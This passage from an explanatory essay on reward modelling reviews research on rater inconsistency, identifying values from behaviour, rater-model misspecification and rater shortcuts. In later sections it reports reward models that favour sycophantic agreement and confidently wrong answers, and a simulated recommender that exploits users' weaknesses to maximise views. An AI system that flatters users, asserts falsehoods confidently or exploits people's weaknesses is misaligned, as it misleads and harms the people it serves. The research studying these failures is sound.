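- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or as evasive.
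- They put four down to confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question, having given it 1 on the other occasion.
- They classed one as a real but unsettled view, about a chatbot agreeing with a political statement.

The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so they can't show how often raters change their scores. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about greetings, and classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political values, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. The greeting example is therefore good evidence that some scores mean very little,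 but it doesn't show that raters lack opinions on the questions that matter most for alignment.

### Removing inconsistent raters

The result with the clearest consequences for training comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Average scores also differ by 13.2 points between the more and the less consistent half of the raters. They report this difference as the effect of filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

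This analysis measures "inconsistent" differently, without repeating any questions. For each rater, the researchers measured how widely her scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation expected if her prompts were grouped at random. A rater tends to look consistent if she scores three privacy requests at 95, 100 and 100, and inconsistent if she scores them at 20, 60 and 90. But a rater who gives the second set of scores may simply see differences between the requests, and she might give the same scores next week.

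The less consistent raters were also more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But the correlation could also arise because a strict rater who puts every request in a theme near the top of the scale has little room left to vary. In that case, filtering for consistency removes raters for being lenient or for distinguishing between requests, and the verdicts change because the developer is using ratings from a different group of people.

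The flips came from a simulation that drew five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on filtered ratings would be better, and they describe this as an open question.

### Asking the same rater again

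*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test. Participants compared two chatbot replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changed judgements may have moved only to "about the same". But the researchers found the slight preferences too unreliable to use in building or testing their reward model.

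Raters are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality. The standard is also looser, because one point on a five-point scale corresponds to 25 points out of 100, which Ghafouri and colleagues would have counted as inconsistent.

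The most thorough study of repeated choices is *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. After excluding people who had answered fewer than half the questions, they had 19 raters in the first study and 52 in the second.

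Raters almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but they did so more often on controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues' summary gives a rate of around 10–18% for these pairs, while the averages for the four most divisive pairs are between 10% and 14%. These figures are the share of answers that differed from a rater's own more frequent choice. A rater who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on two given days only about 76% of the time, so the result is closer to the one for chatbot replies than it first appears.

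To see how much this instability affects a fitted model, the researchers then trained a separate model on each rater's choices from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same rater from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because 60 choices are not many to learn from. When a computer generated the choices by a fixed rule (in the second study, the patient who had waited longest, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on), models from different sessions still agreed only about 88% of the time. So about 12 points of the disagreement would remain even if a rater followed this kind of rule perfectly, and real raters added about 8 more.

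Boerstler and colleagues conclude that participants' way of deciding changed from one session to the next. That is possible, but noisy choices could produce the same extra disagreement even if a rater's priorities never changed. The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person, at 73–75%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model of a different person used all of that person's sessions, while each model of the same person used only one. More data makes a model steadier, so these figures probably understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

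### What a changed answer means

A low repeat rate doesn't show whether raters lack opinions or hold them weakly. Suppose raters choose between two replies, with no ties allowed, and give the same answer twice 68% of the time. Perhaps 36% of them have a firm preference and the other 64% choose at random. Half of those choosing at random will repeat their answer by chance, for a total of 36% + 32% = 68%. Or perhaps every rater leans toward one reply and picks it 80% of the time, in which case the chance of two matching answers is 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%.

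Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two groups, because 52% of raters in each would give three identical answers. Asking a fourth time does, because 24% of raters in the first group would split two and two, compared with 15% in the second. The difference matters to a developer because no reward model could predict more than 68% of the first group's answers, while a model given each rater's lean could predict 80% of the second group's.

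Boerstler and colleagues gave raters the same choices repeatedly and found that some answered much more consistently than others. On one controversial pair of patients, 20 raters chose the same patient every time, four split their choices almost evenly, and the rest fell in between.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking raters to explain their choices reveals whether they have a real preference. Fifty raters chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per rater, this page presented the rejected reply as the one the rater had selected. Raters did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One rater had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

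The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. The raters had read unfamiliar text once and could no longer compare the replies side by side, so some may have forgotten what they picked. Others noticed the swaps but said nothing; 40% of participants showed some awareness of them, and some wrote reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, a developer who collects written reasons along with comparisons can't assume that the reasons explain the choices.

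### When a better noise model helps

Defenders of standard practice can reply that reward models already allow for noise, and that developers can add detail where they need it, such as a separate noise level for each rater. Boerstler and colleagues report one finding that supports this reply. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices and found that raters were less stable on controversial pairs whose patients had similar scores, as the model predicts. Raters also took longer when they gave unstable answers to these pairs, so carelessness probably wasn't the main cause.

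Random variation averages out over many answers. If raters choose A 60% of the time, a sample of 100 independent answers will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. Preference datasets often have only one answer per pair, but a neural network can average over many similar pairs.

Averaging ratings does not remove non-attitudes, the answers given by raters who have no opinion. Suppose people with an opinion choose A 88% of the time, which implies a score gap of 2. If a third of the raters have no opinion and choose at random, the overall share falls to 75% and the fitted gap to 1.1. A still ranks higher. But if raters have opinions about some pairs and not others, the model will shrink some gaps more than others, and the relative distances between scores will be wrong.

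Wu produced this kind of shrinkage by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies in Anthropic's data. For the smaller of two reward models, the average gap between the scores halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one it halved at about 33%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checks only how often the model picks the preferred reply could easily miss the problem.

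A developer can estimate the noise in each rater's answers by asking some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, ideally in a different session. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The model can then use these noise estimates to give less weight to answers that carry little information.

When variation leans one way, however, more data makes the model's estimate more precise without correcting the error. In one PluriHarms pair, which words a request for help reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws in two ways, raters' scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points 22% of the time, but the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the pair of reactor requests, differences that large were about as common (24%), but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A model trained on enough scores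 would rate the security requests as about equally harmful and the second reactor request as much less harmful than the first.

Shared working conditions could also push raters' answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They propose a hypothesis and a method but present no data from raters. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation. Their planned pilot would look for this supportive style in the output of three versions of one language model, but they say it could not show that raters' stress was the cause.

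Their arithmetic does show that a small bias in the ratings could have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing the more soothing reply by 15 percentage points. Raters who would otherwise split evenly between two replies now choose the soothing one 53% of the time, which raises its score by 0.12 relative to the other. Reinforcement learning can magnify this difference. If the penalty β for drifting from the starting model is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving the soothing reply over the other rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the shift.

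A richer noise model can remove an effect that pushes ratings in one direction if the data include cases with and without it. Suppose raters choose reply A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. If position adds the same amount for either reply, the score gap between the replies is the average, 0.90, and being on the left adds 0.49. The developer can separate the two only by showing the replies in both positions. If A had always been on the left, the estimated score gap would have been the full 1.39. The developer could correct for stress in the same way with comparable judgements from rested raters, labelled as such, but datasets rarely record this kind of information.

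Wording is harder to correct for, even when the developer has tried several versions. A model could learn that raters give the reactor request 80 in one wording and 65 in the other. But it has no neutral wording to compare them with, and the average of 72.5 would change if the developer added a third version.

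## Can values be told apart from a rater's errors?

A developer who corrects for an answer's position on the screen assumes that nobody values an answer for being on the left. That assumption is clearly safe, but other influences on a rater's choices are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether he can take two common medicines together. One reply is polite, warm and wrong, and the other is blunt and correct. A rater picks the polite reply 88% of the time, so the log odds of her choice are 2. If she follows the Bradley-Terry model, she values the polite reply 2 points more. But perhaps she values the correct reply 1 point more, and the warm tone pushes her 3 points the other way because she mistakes it for a sign of competence. Both explanations give log odds of 2, so the rate at which she picks the polite reply can't show which is right.

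A developer can measure how strongly tone affects a rater by showing her polite and blunt versions of the same answers. But her ratings won't reveal whether she values politeness or is misled by it.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They explain behaviour using a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and confusion, so a rater model is an assumption about the planner.

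"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that we already know exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would tell us nothing new. Its first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

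They then build three odd pairs of reward function and planner out of nothing but the behaviour:

- A perfect chooser gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else, and always picks the highest reward.
- A perfectly perverse chooser gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and always picks the lowest reward.
- An empty chooser has a reward of 0 for everything, and simply acts as she does.

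All three have counterparts in the medicine example. For simplicity, suppose the rater always picks the polite reply. The table adds the everyday explanation that she made a mistake.

| What she values | How she chooses | Which reply would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| The polite reply | Picks what she values more | Polite and wrong |
| The correct reply | Picks what she values less | Blunt and correct |
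| Neither | Clicks on polite replies | Either |
| The correct reply | Mistakes warmth for competence | Blunt and correct |

Modelling a rater's choices as noisy doesn't separate her values from her errors. If we add a number β to the Bradley-Terry model for how well she follows her values, the chance that she picks A over B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A β of 1 with a score gap of 2 gives 88%, and so does a β of −1 with a gap of −2. Developers rule out the second solution by fixing β as a positive number in advance.

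This ambiguity is more serious than the free constants that remain even with a correct rater model, because which reply is best depends on which of these explanations is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result to show that, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

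Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
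2. Each of the three odd pairs takes only a few more lines than the behaviour. For the perfect chooser, these lines are "score 1 if this is what she does, otherwise 0" and "pick the highest score".
3. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

A sensible pair, meaning one that matches our judgement of what the person wants and where she goes wrong, can't be much simpler than these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include the exact size of the error in each case. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann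 acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. They couldn't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

Their result about opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we negate both the reward function and the planner in the sensible pair, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

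One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations like negation and picking a maximum are short. This restriction seems fair, since anyone designing a language around the sensible pair would already need to know that pair. They also argue that other definitions of simplicity, such as one that counts running time, would not solve the problem.

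### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that no algorithm can learn a person's values from her behaviour, however much data it has, without any assumptions about how she chooses or what she is likely to value. But once we assume a planner, behaviour can reveal a lot about values. For example, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, their choices determine the score gaps. The theorem also doesn't prevent us from predicting behaviour, since every pair of planner and values that fits the behaviour makes the same predictions.

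The perverse chooser isn't much of a practical worry, because a developer can rule her out by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want, which few would dispute. That assumption doesn't settle whether the rater in the medicine example likes politeness or is misled by it, because a fairly sensible person could do either. Standard reward modelling assumes she likes it, because it allows only for random errors and so treats anything that consistently affects her choices as something she values.

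People often judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". One example from Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too long to write by hand.

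Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win and have guessed from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she made, but we would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

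### Writing known biases into the rater model

If the problem is a missing assumption, one solution is to take it from psychology. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps in the future counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and the steps are days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, so she will change her mind as the date approaches.

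Their algorithm infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explain a person's route around a small map. In one example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The algorithm can infer that she prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnut shop when she is near it. A model that didn't account for temptation would have to treat her turn as noise.

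The researchers compared the algorithm's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut stop. In the second, people knew nothing about her past and wrote their own explanations. The three types of explanation they gave most often were also the three that scored highest in the model, and temptation came below false beliefs and simple preferences in both rankings.

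In the third, 50 people saw her choose doughnuts twice and the café once, when she took a long detour to avoid a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59% chance that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought she did. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. Still, if people had only counted choices, most would have said that she preferred doughnuts.

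The extra assumptions here came from psychologists, who supplied the form of the bias, and from the researchers, who decided that the walker's undiscounted values are what she really wants. Because the walker was imaginary and had no values to check, the researchers tested their results against other people's intuitions. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs a better standard. To apply their method to the medicine example, a developer would first have to decide that being moved by tone is a bias.

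A bias we know about can make choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her route doesn't reveal which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

### Learning the biases from tasks with known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and tested it on simulated people who had various biases and moved around grids. To get past Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also had to assume either that we know what the person wants on some of the tasks or that her planning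 is close to perfect.

They measured success by the share of the available reward a system would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward function. The method with known goals collected 89.5% on average, and the method that assumed near-perfect planning collected 86.4%. With the same kind of network, the figure was 79.7% when they assumed that people choose noisily in proportion to value, and 67.0% when they assumed perfect choice.

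These gains came with some loss of accuracy, because the network was an imperfect planner. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But the exact program recovered only 9% when the person's choices were noisy.

One of their checks illustrates the theorem in practice. The second method normally starts with a network trained to plan well, then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. When the researchers skipped the initial training and learned the planner and reward together, the network predicted a perfect planner's moves on new grids more accurately (72% correct, up from 64%), so a developer who tested only predictions would have chosen this version. But acting on the inferred reward function earned only 2.6% of the available reward.

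Developers could apply the known-goal method to ratings by including questions with checkable answers and telling raters that only correctness counts. Suppose our rater picks the correct answer 95% of the time when both answers have the same tone, but only 70% of the time when the wrong one is more polite. The log odds of a correct choice are 2.9 and 0.8, so the effect of politeness on her choices is about 2.1 log odds. Developers could then subtract 2.1 from the scores of polite answers to other questions.

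This correction would be reasonable for questions about medicines. But if the user's mother has just died, a kind tone may be a large part of what makes a reply good, and the correction would remove something the rater values. The developer assumes that the rater makes the same error on both kinds of question, and also decides what counts as the goal on the test questions.

Learning people's biases can also be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos to users who have both preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system given both and designed to maximise completed views got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that always picked the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. The size of the harm depends on an invented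 scoring formula, but any system designed only to maximise views would have an incentive to exploit weaknesses.

### Treating feedback as a nearly rational choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting feedback by treating everything a person does, from comparing two options to switching off a robot, as a choice that roughly maximises her reward. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how reliably she chooses well. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β added.

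To use the recipe, a developer must specify which options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. If someone switches a robot off, for example, she could have let it continue, so she must prefer a robot that stays where it is to one that finishes what it was doing. The recipe also lets a developer combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities.

Even in a simple comparison, the developer can misidentify the options the rater is choosing between. A rater may know that the polite reply is wrong but choose it because she wants to train the chatbot to be polite. In that case she is choosing between two future chatbots rather than between two replies. This seems to happen. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement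 when they believed their answers would train a system.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by showing that it describes a person who comes within a certain distance of the best reward on average and is otherwise as random as possible. This justification assumes that people do fairly well by their own standards. Combining many kinds of feedback doesn't remove the need for that assumption, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Jeon and colleagues also warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

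### How wrong can the rater model be?

No rater model will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage small errors in the model do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for people demonstrating a task. They first show that, for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of the person, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function is inferred badly wrong.

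The construction is quite artificial. It changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, and it needs actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. A choice between two replies isn't like that. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their values:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

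Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward function moves away from the best fit. If c is reasonably large, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also report experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, in which small errors in the model of the person didn't cause large errors in the reward.

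The guarantee may be weak for ratings. In the Bradley-Terry model, c cannot exceed σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) for any score gap d we allow. This limit is 0.25 for a gap of 0 but only 0.0066 for a gap of 5, which makes the multiplier 2/c at least about 300. When raters are nearly certain, a tiny error in their assumed choice probabilities can correspond to a large error in the scores.

The developer also can't measure the model's error as the theorem does, because the theorem compares the real person with the assumed one when both have the true reward function, which the developer doesn't know. Suppose our rater does value the correct reply more, by 1 point. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that she would choose the polite reply 27% of the time, but she actually chooses it 88% of the time, so the model is badly wrong about her. The developer, however, fits a gap of 2 points in favour of the polite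 reply, and the model then appears to describe her perfectly.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

Researchers can test rater models when they know the true reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this by teaching participants the scoring rules of a delivery game. In one version, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants watched two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

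Most reward modelling for tasks with many steps assumes that people comparing two stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward, called its partial return. People may instead judge the quality of the decisions, which the regret model measures by how much each decision reduces the best total reward still achievable.

Suppose the destination is five moves to the east and a coin is three moves to the west. One driver goes west and takes the coin, for a total of −2. Another drives three moves east, for a total of −3. The partial return model predicts that people will choose the first driver 73% of the time. But she is now eight moves from the destination and can finish with at most 40 points, while the second driver can finish with 45, the best possible score from the start. Their regrets are 5 and 0, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the second driver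 more than 99% of the time.

If people judge decisions but a developer assumes they judge totals, the fitted reward will make driving east look valuable in itself. In a game without chance events, this is potential shaping, so in theory it doesn't change which route is best on that map. But a neural network that has learned to reward driving east may still do so on a map where the destination is to the west.

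Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Knox and others (2022) found that regret described people's preferences better and led to more accurate reward functions. The difference mostly disappears for chatbots that give a single answer, because there are no later steps to consider. It could matter more for systems that carry out long tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people's choices to fit an existing model, rather than looking for a better model of people. They first showed one group the partial return of each stretch and another group its regret, without telling either group to use the number. Each group's choices moved towards the model based on the number it saw, and the researchers learned good reward functions from these choices more often, except with the largest partial return datasets, where the results were equal. This was only a proof of concept, since a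 developer who could display these numbers would already know the reward function.

They then trained groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge by it. Both groups again fitted their assigned model better than untrained people did. Training in regret also improved the learned reward functions, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so making raters fit a model doesn't guarantee a better result. When participants learned the method in one game and judged another, only the partial return training still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret, which is harder, tired people out. Simply rewording the question helped in some settings.

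The researchers describe their method as changing how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That was easy in a game where participants had been given the scoring rules. With the medicine question, a developer could train raters to ignore tone, which would make their choices easier to interpret. But the reward model would then learn the developer's view of how much politeness matters, whatever the raters thought.

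## What does the model learn when raters take shortcuts?

A rater can notice many features of an answer, such as politeness, length, layout, a confident tone and agreement with the user, faster than she can judge the answer itself. If she chooses by one of these cues instead of evaluating the full answer, she is taking a shortcut, and the reward model will learn to reward the cue because it predicts her choices.

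Suppose a rater compares answers about tenancy law and has no time to look up the law. She has noticed that longer answers tend to be more thorough, so she picks the longer one 80% of the time, whatever it says. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices gives the longer answer a score 1.39 points higher, which is the log odds of 80%. If the longer answer really is better in 70% of pairs, she picks the better answer 62% of the time, so her choices contain some information about quality. But a reward model that only measures length can predict 80% of her choices, while one that always identified the better answer would predict 62%. A developer who chooses the model that best predicts her ratings will therefore choose the one that measures length.

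More careful raters wouldn't entirely solve this. If they looked up the law and always picked the better answer, the longer one would still win 70% of the time. A network that can't judge the law but can easily measure length would predict their choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.85 points higher. The network would be taking a shortcut that the raters never took. To find out whether raters are taking the shortcut too, a developer can show them pairs of answers that differ only in padding, which careful raters would not reward.

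### Length, citations and layout

Researchers estimate the effect of length by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model and fitting the model to votes from websites where visitors compare answers from two language models. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for SciArena, a site for questions about scientific literature. The paper lists higher coefficients for other sites: 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, a general site, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. Each unit of extra length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.15 at a coefficient of 0.141 and by 1.39 at 0.33. *SciArena* presents its lower coefficient as a sign of more reliable votes. Its votes may be more reliable, but the coefficient doesn't separate raters who use length as a shortcut from those who prefer a longer answer because it is better.

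Citations make a cleaner test, because a source that is irrelevant to the claim adds no value. *Search Arena* (2025) counted how many citations in each answer supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to the claim they were attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded them almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

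Raters don't always take shortcuts. SciArena's users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions favoured a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Raters can spot such a mismatch at a glance, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim.

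*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with people on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one cue. A language model rewrote each answer to add padding, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. It then rewrote that version to remove the cue, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

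The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. Across all five cues, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On average, the cues had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The human verdicts are noisy because each pair had only three judges, but noise alone can't explain disagreement above 50%.

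On the pairs involving lists, the reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, because people also preferred lists, even when the content was the same. People may have been taking a shortcut, or they may sensibly prefer answers that are easy to read.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, or log odds of just 0.18. They suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances like these into strong preferences. But they did not train a model on data without the imbalance, so some of the preference for jargon may have come from elsewhere.

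### Confidence and agreement

A reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, because the hedge at least warns the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this and found that every reward model it examined significantly favoured the confident wrong answer. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Anthropic's reward model made the same mistake when it scored the invented claim about 270 electors above an admission of ignorance. These tests don't show whether the models learned this preference from raters.

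Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount an older analysis of existing preference data, in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy".

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on sycophancy are more mixed. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but their choices still differed from people's on 40.6% of individual pairs, which is not much better than chance. A model can therefore agree with users at the right rate overall but in the wrong cases.

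### Before and after training

None of these studies shows how training on a particular set of ratings changes what a reward model rewards. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of an open-source reward model. The earlier version was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarising text, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

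The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in Anthropic's data for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the developers meant the model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features. They then fitted

score = constant for the prompt + sum of (imprint × feature present)

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The imprint is the number of points by which the score rises when a text has the feature and the other labels stay the same. The constant absorbs the arbitrary zero point that each prompt has.

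Training on these ratings raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Scores ran from about −7 to 7 before training and −8.5 to 6 after. So the model learned to value harmlessness, as intended, and its unintended preference for eloquence weakened but did not disappear. Eloquence already had a large imprint in the earlier version, so these raters can't have been its only source.

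An imprint is still a correlation, and the researchers chose which features to call spoilers. Their 17 spoilers include breaches of privacy and sexually explicit content, which Anthropic presumably wanted a harmless assistant to avoid. Eloquent answers may also be clearer in ways that the other 18 labels don't cover.

The later model still ranked 26% of the pairs in its own training data the wrong way round, down from 43%. These include 8% of all pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. The rater may have been mistaken on some of these. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong.

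In a further test, another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features the researchers tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new mistake rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, and smaller than one might expect from the results on confidence.

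Simple cues can also raise a reward model's measured performance. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the same Anthropic data and then gave them four extra measurements for each answer: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The models' ability to separate preferred from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Toxicity and refusals are relevant to harmlessness, so not all of the gain comes from shortcuts.

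### A model of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical account of raters who don't look closely. It draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of finding out more before they choose against the effort it takes. Someone who does this perfectly follows a logistic curve like the Bradley-Terry model's, except that the difference in value is divided by the cost of information, and a term is added for whichever option she leaned towards beforehand. Xing takes a simplified version as an assumption:

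log odds of a choice = default + attention × true difference

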